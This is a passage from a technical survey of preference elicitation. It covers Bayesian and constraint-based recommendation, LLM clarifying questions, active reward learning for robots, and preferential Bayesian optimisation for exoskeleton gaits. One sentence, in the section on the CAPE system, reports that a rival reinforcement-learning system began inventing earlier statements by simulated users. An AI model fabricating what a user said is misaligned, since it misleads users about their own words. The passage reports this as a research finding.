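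The other approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it after each answer. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility. If all values of *w* are equally likely at first, B has an expected utility of 0.6, and A and C have 0.5 each. The expected value of information is the average amount by which an answer would improve the recommendation. If the system asks the buyer to compare A with C, either answer raises the preferred option's expected utility to 0.75. That is 0.15 more than B's 0.6, so the question's expected value of information is 0.15.

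Learning *w* exactly would be worth 0.16. After one answer, learning everything else about this buyer would be worth only 0.01, which may be less than the nuisance of another question. Braziunas and Boutilier choose their questions by this measure.

The two approaches differ most when a buyer makes a mistake. Suppose *w* is really 0.1 and the buyer picks A over C by accident. The constraint permanently rules out the true weight, and the system recommends A and reports a maximum loss of 0.1 when the actual loss is 0.8. A Bayesian system can allow for errors. If it assumes one answer in ten is wrong, A's expected utility rises only to 0.70, which is still enough to recommend it. If it assumes more than three in ten are wrong, it keeps recommending B until it has more evidence.

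Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, measured the effect of wrong answers on eight real datasets with 14 to 118 options. Simulated decision-makers gave 20 to 80 comparisons each, and the researchers reversed some of the answers, choosing the pairs that were closest in value. The constraint method sampled weights that fitted the answers and discarded answers that caused contradictions. It didn't use minimax regret, but it ran the same risk of excluding the true weights. The score is the average share of sampled utility functions that put a pair of options in the right order. These are the results for the dataset with 14 options:

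| Wrong answers | Constraints | Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| 20% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| 30% | 79.9% | 85.6% |

When no answers were wrong, the constraint-based method did better on seven of the eight datasets. When 10% were wrong, the Bayesian method did better on all eight, but by less than half a percentage point. At 30%, it led by about two percentage points on most of them.

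### Planning several questions ahead

Choosing each question only for its immediate value can lead to more questions than necessary. In the laptop example, comparing A with B first is worth 0.14, slightly less than the 0.15 for comparing A with C. But it settles the choice immediately if the buyer prefers A, which happens 40% of the time. Otherwise, comparing B with C settles it. Starting with A and B therefore takes 1.6 questions on average, while starting with A and C always takes two.

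Wang and colleagues built a framework that plans ahead. It uses an additive utility function in which each attribute's scale consists of straight segments, so the scale can level off or steepen. The rises along all the segments are non-negative and add up to 1. The framework models uncertainty about these rises with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of such numbers, and starts with all sets equally likely.

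Answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. No simple formula gives the exact distribution after an answer, so the framework uses variational inference to search for the closest Dirichlet distribution. Each update takes less than a second. This speed matters because planning requires computing many updates for answers the buyer has not yet given.

The framework values a sequence of questions by how far it would reduce the variance of this distribution. There are too many sequences to check them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. For each question it asks, the framework runs 300 iterations of the following steps:

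1. Follow a promising branch of the tree of possible questions, using an upper confidence bound much as RUCB does.
2. Add a new question to the end of that branch.
3. Fill the remaining rounds with random questions and predicted answers, and calculate the reduction in variance.
4. Use the result to update the average score of every question on the branch.

It then asks the first question with the best average score.

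The researchers used the real datasets to test only the inference method. To test how the questions were chosen, they generated problems with six to ten options and two to five criteria, and simulated the buyers. They compared the remaining uncertainty after two, four, six and eight questions, which gave 640 results for each method. Tree search left a lower variance than one one-step rule in 466 results (73%) and a lower variance than another in 477 (75%).

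That measure favours tree search, because the one-step rules aim to reduce other kinds of uncertainty. One rule targets uncertainty about which option in each pair is better, and tree search beat it on that target in 64% of cases. The other targets uncertainty about each option's rank, and tree search beat it on that target in 67% of cases.

Planning may not account for all of this gain. When the researchers extended the one-step rules to look two questions ahead, one rule did slightly worse on its own measure. They didn't test a one-step rule that targets variance, which would have isolated the effect of planning. None of the three measures shows whether the buyer ended up with a better product. A system designed to reduce variance may keep asking about weights that can no longer affect the choice, such as values of *w* between 0.6 and 1 in the laptop example.

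### Asking in ordinary language

A language model can ask a buyer what the laptop is for, whereas a method that only asks the buyer to compare two laptops cannot. Language models are less reliable at choosing questions that build on earlier answers. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the game 20 Questions. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals when it made up its own questions.

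In their method, the language model lists possible targets, discards those that conflict with the answers so far, and proposes several questions. The method then asks the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce uncertainty most. GPT-4o's score rose to 93. Without the step that discards conflicting targets, it fell to 25, because the model kept considering animals that earlier answers had ruled out. Across all the models and categories, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points.

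The gain was smaller for preferences. The same researchers had a language model play 200 film fans, each with a written description of their tastes. After asking up to five multiple-choice questions, the system recommended ten films and the simulated fan rated them. Choosing questions by information gain improved the ratings, most clearly when the system and the fan used different kinds of language model, but simple prompting was a stronger baseline than in the game. Taste is harder to identify than an animal, and people with the same taste may answer a question differently.

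The order of questions also matters. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a model to begin with broad questions, such as favourite genres, before asking about directors. They removed details from complete profiles of film viewers one at a time, starting with the most specific. The model then learned to ask the question that would restore each missing detail. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), people chose between possible replies in eight sample dialogues. Questions about attributes suited the early stages, while questions about particular items became more popular as preferences grew more definite.

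An assistant also has to decide whether a question is worth asking. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) measures the user's benefit as *n* − *k* − *B*, where *n* is the number of relevant preferences, *k* is the number of questions and *B* is the number of preferences the assistant guesses wrong. Each question therefore reduces the benefit by 1, as does each wrong guess. If every preference is an independent coin flip, a question prevents only half a wrong guess on average, so the assistant should never ask. If one answer reveals five preferences that always go together, it prevents 2.5 wrong guesses on average, so the assistant should ask.

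*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that uses links between preferences to adapt a chatbot's style of answering to each user. CAPE learns from other people's complete profiles that, for instance, those who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of the profile. Each task has 15 possible criteria, and users typically care about only two to four of them, so five random questions would find about one of the three that matter to an average user.

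CAPE's answers matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a rival system that used reinforcement learning to work out what to ask without an explicit model of preferences. CAPE also needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions, despite having about 12,000 parameters to the rival's 8 billion. Most of the gain came from the learned links between preferences, and adapting the questions to earlier answers saved about one question per conversation. The advantage depends on having complete profiles to learn from, whereas the rival learned only from a score at the end of each conversation.

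Simulated users can also hide faults that a real buyer would notice. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, the reinforcement-learning system began to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

### When the attributes or the formula are wrong

All these methods use their current model to choose what to ask, so a mistake in the model could affect every later question. In the laptop example, suppose the buyer's true weight *w* is 0.8, but A has a noisy keyboard that the shop doesn't record, which lowers its utility by 0.5. The true utilities are then 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. The buyer prefers A to C and B to A, so a constraint method infers that *w* lies between 0.5 and 0.6. It correctly recommends B.

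Now the shop adds laptop D, with quality 0.9, cheapness 0.1 and a quiet keyboard. D is worth 0.74 to this buyer, but at most 0.58 under the inferred weights. Nothing prompts the system to ask about D, so it never detects the mistake.

An incorrect formula can do similar damage even if the attribute list is complete. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four features worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, where having the first three together subtracts 10. A buyer with these preferences likes the third feature on its own but prefers the first two without it. An additive function can't represent this, because the third feature's utility would have to be both above and below zero.

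When no weights fit the answers, a constraint method at least reveals a problem. A Bayesian method may instead treat one of the answers as a mistake. The tolerance that protects it from careless answers can therefore also hide a wrong formula.

Gilbert and colleagues let the stated preferences determine the formula. Their method looks for the smallest set of terms that explains the comparisons, and adds terms for combinations of features only when needed. The example requires five terms, whereas a function with every combination of up to three features has 14. The method predicts a preference only if all the simplest explanations imply it. For instance, if the comparisons give only the order of the four single features, their values could be 1, 2, 3 and 5 or 1, 3, 4 and 5. The first set favours features one and four over features two and three, and the second favours the reverse, so the method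 makes no prediction. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but in a live dialogue such a pair would be a natural next question.

CLEO, an algorithm by Campigotto and colleagues, revises its formula while it questions the buyer. It starts with only the catalogue's attributes and combines them into logical conditions, such as "a garden or a nearby park". Each time the buyer compares two complete options, CLEO refits the conditions' weights with a penalty that sets most of them to zero, leaving a few conditions that explain the answers. It then uses the revised formula to choose the next two options. CLEO tolerates contradictory answers and can recover from poor early choices. On a task with only yes-or-no attributes, it outperformed an established Bayesian method.

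*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding new dimensions of preference during a conversation. The system helps investors choose a portfolio. A language model turns their free-text remarks into evidence about the weights of a linear utility function, and suggests a new dimension if a remark fits none of the existing ones. The system can also record firm rules that disqualify a portfolio whatever its score.

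In tests with simulated investors, GUIDE gave better early recommendations than previous systems and language models alone, but mixing several kinds of question made its later recommendations less stable. It ends the questions once its ranking of all the portfolios has been steady for several rounds. This rule is stricter than necessary for choosing one portfolio, because uncertainty about the order of two poor portfolios can prolong the questions.

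These methods address the objection about the formula better than the one about the attributes. CLEO can combine only attributes listed in the catalogue, and GUIDE accepts a new dimension only if it corresponds to measured features of the options, so neither could represent keyboard noise that nobody had recorded. A buyer who tries two laptops side by side still takes the noise into account, and a utility-free method would learn from that choice without being given the reason. But it would need direct comparisons of D and every other contender, which takes far more than five questions.

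## Learning a robot's reward function with active queries

A robot can generate new behaviour for every question it asks a person, whereas a laptop shop can ask only about the laptops it stocks. The person typically watches two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), such as two ways for a car to change lanes, and picks the better one. The system uses these choices to fit a reward function, the usual name in robotics for a utility function over behaviour.

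The main alternative is to have people demonstrate what they want. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that robot arms with many joints are hard to control and that people don't always want a robot to copy them. Earlier research suggests, for instance, that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

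Most of this work uses a reward that is linear in a few features:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, each φ measures one feature of it, and each *w* is an unknown weight. For a simulated car, the features are its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance from other vehicles. The researchers choose the features in advance, so the system has four weights to learn. They also limit the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector, to 1, because doubling every weight would leave the order of the trajectories unchanged. (A weighted sum can be too rigid, which is why Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use a Gaussian process instead.)

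### From one answer to the next question

Like the Bayesian methods for choosing laptops, the system keeps a probability distribution over the weights, called its belief. In practice this is a sample of a hundred to a thousand possible sets of weights, each of which serves as a hypothesis about the person. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose two trajectories whose comparison would be useful under the current belief.
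2. Show them to the person and record the choice.
3. Multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to that choice, then rescale so that the total is 1.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the only two features are distance from other cars and speed, and two hypotheses are equally likely. The "cautious" hypothesis gives distance a weight of 1 and speed a weight of 0, and the "hurried" hypothesis reverses these weights. Trajectory A keeps 2.2 units more distance than trajectory B, and B is 2.2 units faster. A cautious person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2.2) = 0.9, and a hurried person picks it with probability 0.1.

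If the person picks A, the probability of the cautious hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Picking A a second time raises it to 0.99, while picking B instead returns it to 0.5.

### Volume removal

Much of the work is in step 1. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a rule called volume removal, which selects the question expected to remove the most "volume", meaning the total probability of the hypotheses before rescaling. This total starts at 1 and shrinks when the person answers, because each hypothesis's probability is multiplied by the probability it gave to the person's choice.

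This sounds reasonable, but Bıyık and colleagues proved that comparing a trajectory with itself can achieve the highest possible score. For two options, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let *p* be the probability that the person picks A, averaged over all the hypotheses. If the person picks A, a volume of *p* remains, so the answer removes 1 − *p*. If the person picks B, the answer removes *p*.
2. The person picks A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. The expected volume removed is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).
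3. This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.5. No question can score higher.
4. Two identical trajectories have equal rewards whatever the weights are, so every hypothesis predicts an even chance. That makes *p* one half and the score 0.5.

The answer to this question halves the probability of every hypothesis, so rescaling restores the original belief. The score depends on how much total probability the answer removes, but not on whether some hypotheses lose more than others.

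A programmer could easily exclude exact copies, but near-copies cause the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car learning how fast its passenger wants it to merge, when any speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour seems equally likely. Under a rule that only splits the range in half, the passenger would have to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, which feel the same.

### Information gain

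Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90% chance has 0.47 bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, which reflects how hard the person finds the choice. A good question has an answer that the system can't predict but the person can give easily.

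In the example with the cautious and hurried hypotheses, each hypothesis holds half the belief, and one gives A a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The average probability of A is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis the answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the question yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the question yields no information.

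| Chance of A under half the hypotheses | Chance of A under the other half | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the same score to the first three questions, although only the third reveals much. It also ranks a question that compares a trajectory with itself above the question in the fourth row, which would yield 0.28 bits. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

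Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues' model of this answer includes a parameter for the smallest difference a person can notice. At the value they used, someone who sees two identical trajectories says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. The expected volume removed is then 0.64, slightly less than the maximum of 0.67 for three possible answers, so the useless question comparing identical trajectories is no longer the best one.

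Both rules optimise only the next question, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), the same group's first paper on information gain, included a proof that this shortcut stays close to the best possible sequence. The 2020 paper drops that guarantee because the property it relies on doesn't hold when questions depend on earlier answers.

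The 2020 paper keeps a stopping rule. Each question has a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the system stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. The two have to be on the same scale, so someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: the car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal, and an abstract linear system. They drew 100 random sets of true weights, simulated a person's noisy answers, and chose each question from a pool of 500,000. They measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

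Alignment rose faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on the early questions. But *Asking Easy Questions* reports that they made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random questions. Much of the difference in ease between the two methods therefore comes from volume-removal questions being unusually hard.

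The researchers then tested the rules on people, with 15 participants for the car and the tossing robot and 12 for a physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. With volume removal, they more often said they couldn't tell the two options apart, and this difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. Participants in those two tasks then compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain.

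Participants ranked the features by importance before the questions began, which was meant to encourage consistent answers. People who haven't thought about their priorities might be harder to learn from.

A demonstration at the start can replace many questions. In simulations with volume-removal questions, one demonstration and ten comparisons gave the same alignment as 30 comparisons alone for the car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for the Fetch arm. Three demonstrations worked less well than one for the Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Several poor demonstrations can lead the system to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

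### Asking in batches

Choosing good questions takes time. In another study with the physical Fetch arm, the system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. A system can save time by choosing a batch of questions together and updating its belief only after the person has answered them all. Several people who share the same preferences can also divide a batch among themselves and answer at the same time.

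Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured the saving with batches of ten:

| Task | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tossing robot | 149.3 | 3.9 |

The batched times are for successive elimination, one of four selection methods tested. The simplest method takes the ten highest-scoring questions, but these tend to be nearly identical, so answering one makes the others redundant. Successive elimination starts with 200 high-scoring questions, finds the two that are most alike, removes the lower-scoring one, and repeats until ten remain.

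*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) added a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. In a simple version, two questions with information gains g₁ and g₂ and similarity *s* get a joint score of g₁²g₂²(1 − *s*²). Two questions with gains of 0.5 bits each and a similarity of 0.95 score 0.006. Replacing one of them with a question that has a gain of 0.4 bits and a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the score to 0.040. The method learned fastest in four of five simulated tasks, and successive elimination was fastest in the fifth.

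With batching, the later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to the earlier ones. In the worst case, nine of every ten questions remove no volume, so the guarantee for volume removal requires ten times as many questions as asking one at a time. The actual loss was smaller in Bıyık and Sadigh's simulation of a linear system, where batches needed more questions than single queries but fewer than random selection.

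For a given amount of computing time, batches did much better. By the 2024 timings, four minutes of computing is enough for about six single questions about the car, or more than 70 in batches. Biyik and colleagues found their new batch method clearly ahead of both single and random questions over the first four minutes. The batch methods were faster partly because they picked from trajectories generated in advance, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of possible actions for each question. That search also failed to find good questions for the lunar lander and the tossing robot, where single questions did worse than batches even for the same number of answers.

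Ten people then answered 150 batched questions for each of two tasks. Judging by the resulting behaviour, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tosses. Three participants preferred the nearer basket, while others aimed for the farther one. One driver preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses to keep up speed.

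### Ensemble disagreement against random questions

Uncertainty is fairly easy to estimate for a linear reward with four weights, but neural networks have far too many parameters for the same approach. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead used an ensemble of separately trained reward models for simulated robots and Atari games. Their system drew many pairs of short trajectory segments, had each model predict which segment a person would prefer, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

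They also tested what happened when they replaced this rule with random selection, and found that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested that the expected value of information would be a better basis for choosing. (Ensembles now serve the same purpose for language models.)

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) makes a broader comparison. Its system takes segments from recorded behaviour, fits a neural reward model to comparisons between them, and trains a policy on the same recordings. The system can measure uncertainty with an ensemble or with dropout, which means randomly switching off parts of a single network to see how much its predictions change. The paper tests both disagreement and information gain with each method. Disagreement is *p*(1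 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of models that pick the first segment.

They first checked whether 17 existing tasks tested reward learning at all. In many of them, a policy trained with a constant reward did about as well as one trained with the true reward, so a good score proved little about the questions. They concentrated on five tasks where the reward mattered more. In these results, 100 is the performance with the true reward and 0 is that of a random policy:

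| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

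Ensemble disagreement beat random questions in four of the five tasks, and ensemble information gain did so in three. With dropout, disagreement beat random questions in only one task and information gain in none. The acquisition rules were the same, so the source of the uncertainty estimates seems to matter more than the formula applied to them. If the estimates are poor, the system concentrates on uninformative questions, whereas random questions at least cover a variety of behaviour. These results are averages of only three runs with simulated answers, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

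Random query selection is still common. *LEMUR* (2026), which fits a separate reward model to each of several teachers, samples its queries uniformly by default.

### Questions about what demonstrations left open

Even a good acquisition rule can waste questions if it starts from a misleading belief. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug upright and away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it comes to another person. The demonstrations then wrongly suggest that this distance doesn't matter. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note that a standard system uses its first questions to correct this error.

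Their method sorts the features into three groups before any questions begin. It detects neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and uses a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table. It then edits the belief, which it represents as a Gaussian distribution:

- **Well-demonstrated features** keep the estimates from the demonstrations.
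- **Neglected features** lose their estimates, so the belief treats all values of their weights as equally plausible.
- **Irrelevant features** get weights close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects trajectories that differ in them.

The system can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. This requires a change to the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people weigh every feature. Merker and colleagues multiply each feature's contribution to the choice by an attention value β:

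P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁w₁d₁ + β₂w₂d₂ + …))

where each *d* is the difference between A and B in one feature. A value of zero means that the person ignored the feature.

For example, suppose that trajectory A passes 2 units farther from the person than B but 3 units closer to the laptop, and that both distances have a weight of 0.6. For someone who considers both features, the weighted difference is 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, and they pick A 35% of the time. For someone who follows the instruction to consider only the distance from the person, the difference is 1.2, and they pick A 77% of the time. If the system assumed that this second person considered both features, it would treat a choice of A as evidence that the laptop mattered less than it does.

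Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two scenes, carrying a utensil near a stove and coffee near a laptop. They tried every way of neglecting one or two of the four relevant features in each scene, which gave 20 cases. Rewards learned from the edited belief scored on average 13.0% higher than those from the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. The edited belief also did better than a rule that kept the misleading belief and looked for information about the neglected features. When the method wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and started from a worse position.

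Directing people's attention helped at first, but when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the gains later shrank. Answers based only on the distance from the person can't show how to trade it off against the distance from the laptop.

In a study with 12 participants, the edited belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't significantly prefer to have them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the highlighted feature, and another liked balancing the features without help. The researchers told participants which goals to apply and gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the system could detect neglected features or learn people's own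 preferences.

### What a fitted reward adds to a winning trajectory

If the only goal is to find the best trajectory in one fixed scene, learning all the reward weights can waste data. In *APReL*, a paper on a software library for these methods, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note that query-selection rules based on regret or Thompson sampling need less data for that purpose.

The extra knowledge helps when the scene changes. A winning trajectory that steers around an obstacle may hit the obstacle if someone moves it 20 centimetres. With a reward function, the robot can plan a new path that balances the same considerations. Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people who taught the physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person trained one system with five demonstrations and another with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Both systems fitted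 a reward, which the researchers used to train policies for altered scenes. Participants judged that the arm performed the task better when its reward came partly from comparisons.

The system trained only on demonstrations had often learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one new scene, where the obstacle was closer, the arm sometimes didn't reach for the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward, and that passing the obstacle subtracts the obstacle's weight times its closeness, which is 0.5 in the original scene and 1.5 in the new one. If the true weight is 0.5, the arm should reach for the goal in both scenes. If the system learns a weight of 1, the arm still reaches in the original scene (1 − 0.5 = 0.5), so the error doesn't show there, but it stays put in the new one (1 − 1.5 = −0.5). A learned reward can therefore transfer mistakes as well as knowledge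 to new situations, which is why Merker and colleagues' attention to neglected features matters.

A fitted reward can also produce better behaviour than any the person saw. Shin and colleagues had recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze. None contained a complete anticlockwise circuit, but comparisons of short segments taught the system a reward for circling in that direction. The policy trained on it circled the maze repeatedly, and all six participants in a pilot study were able to teach this behaviour. In another test, the recordings showed a cart moving at random with a pole attached. The pole stayed balanced in view for an average of 23 out of 200 time steps in the recordings, and for 111 under the learned policy. A method that only keeps the winner of each comparison could at best have returned one of the recorded segments.

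## Tuning an exoskeleton with preferential Bayesian optimisation

Wandercraft's Atalante exoskeleton has 12 motorised joints and does the walking for people who can't use their legs. Engineers compute a library of gaits in advance, and an operator picks one by settings such as step length, step duration and pelvis tilt. A gait that suits one wearer may be uncomfortable for another. Engineers often tune powered leg braces to reduce the wearer's energy use, but that is a poor measure of comfort in Atalante because its wearers don't have to exert themselves.

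In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) had wearers compare gaits instead. These comparisons take more effort than judging clips of a robot, because the wearer has to walk in every gait and people have trouble remembering more than two at once. Preferential Bayesian optimisation suits such demanding comparisons because its surrogate model uses each answer to update the estimates for many gaits, and its acquisition rule focuses the trials on finding a good one.

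### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can represent a preference for steps of medium length, unlike a weighted sum of the settings, which is always highest at the shortest or longest step. It treats the utility of every gait as an unknown number with a normal distribution (a bell curve), and specifies how these numbers vary together. Before the first trial, each utility might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

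The kernel is the function that determines how closely two utilities are related. Tucker and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel:

correlation = e^(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here *d* is the distance between two gaits' settings and ℓ is the length scale, which was 3 centimetres for step length in the first trials. The utilities of two step lengths 1 centimetre apart then have a correlation of 0.95, which falls to 0.61 at 3 centimetres and 0.004 at 10 centimetres.

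Suppose the utility of a 13-centimetre step were known to be exactly 1. The estimate for a 12-centimetre step would rise from 0 to 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The estimate for a 10-centimetre step would rise to 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The surrogate is therefore a smooth curve whose uncertainty is small near the tested gaits and large elsewhere.

### Learning from comparisons

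Wearers report which gait they prefer, so the surrogate also needs a pairwise likelihood, a formula for the chance of each answer given the utilities. The usual choice assumes that the wearer feels each gait's utility plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and prefers the gait that feels better:

P(A beats B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / √2σ)

Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Its curve looks much like the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. In later studies, the same group switched to the logistic curve because it worked better. The logistic curve gives surprising answers a higher probability.

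An answer in favour of A means that u(A) − u(B), plus some error, is above zero. Wu and Gardner use this to work out the new estimate for any option C, taking √2σ to be 1:

new estimate = old estimate + h × Cov(u(C), u(A) − u(B)) / √(Var(u(A) − u(B)) + 1)

The factor *h* is larger when the answer is more surprising, and equals 0.80 when both answers were equally likely. Suppose a wearer with no earlier answers prefers a 13-centimetre step to a 10-centimetre one. The difference between their utilities has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.787, which makes the square root in the formula 1.34. The covariance for the 13-centimetre step is 1 − 0.607 = 0.393, which raises its estimate to 0.23. The estimate for the 10-centimetre step falls to −0.23.

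For a 16-centimetre step, the covariance is 0.607 − 0.135 = 0.471, and the estimate rises to 0.28. This untested gait now has a higher estimate than the winner because the answer is some evidence that utility increases with step length.

### Why the posterior needs approximating

If wearers could report utilities with normally distributed errors, the posterior (the updated distribution) would also be normal and easy to calculate. A comparison instead multiplies the bell curve by an S-shaped curve, which removes most of one side and leaves a lopsided distribution. Each further comparison makes that distribution more complicated.

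Many systems use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utilities and fits a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there. This can be badly wrong even after one answer. Suppose the difference in utility between A and B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the wearer is very consistent (√2σ = 0.1), and A wins:

| | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
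|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Chance that B is really better | 3% | 27% |

The exact curve rises steeply just above zero and then falls slowly, so its peak is far below its mean.

In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021) proved that the exact posterior under this likelihood is a skew Gaussian process, which generalises the Gaussian process to allow lopsided distributions. They also found an efficient way to sample from it. In an example with seven comparisons of points on a known curve, the Laplace approximation greatly underestimated both the mean and the range of plausible values at a point near the maximum.

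They then continued the search to see whether this mattered. The two surrogates led to almost the same first query. For the second query, the exact surrogate led to a point very close to the maximum, while the Laplace version led to the edge of the search space. The exact surrogate also performed better on six benchmark functions with one to six dimensions, in tests with 100 duels and results averaged over 20 runs. This held for every acquisition rule they tried, and the exact surrogate took less computing time.

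Other approximations have different faults. Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020) compared two of them with a slow but accurate simulation in *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization*. Expectation propagation, which adjusts a normal distribution to match the effect of each answer, was very close to the simulation after one batch of comparisons but too uncertain after the second. Variational inference was too confident, which could make a search settle too early.

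### A surrogate over pairs

So far, each gait has had one utility. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) instead fitted the Gaussian process to pairs of options. Its input is a duel, such as a 13-centimetre step against a 10-centimetre one, and a logistic function turns its output into the probability that the first option wins. The result is a smooth version of the preference matrix, in which similar duels have similar win probabilities.

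González and colleagues derive these chances from differences in utility, but note that other choices are possible. A wearer might prefer short steps to medium ones, medium steps to long ones, and long steps to short ones. No set of utilities fits these preferences, but a surrogate over pairs can represent them. The system then recommends the option with the highest average chance of being preferred to the others.

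The drawback is that the surrogate has twice as many inputs, so it would need 12 for six gait settings. González and colleagues' experiments also don't show the benefit of doing without utilities, because the simulated answers came from utility functions.

Smoothness helped a great deal on a two-dimensional test function with 900 options. A dueling bandit algorithm that treated the options as unrelated had to try each one before it made any progress, and was still settling after nearly 4,000 rounds. The pair surrogate proposed its solution after 200 duels. A method can therefore share information between duels without a utility function, provided that similar duels have similar results.

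### Choosing the next duel

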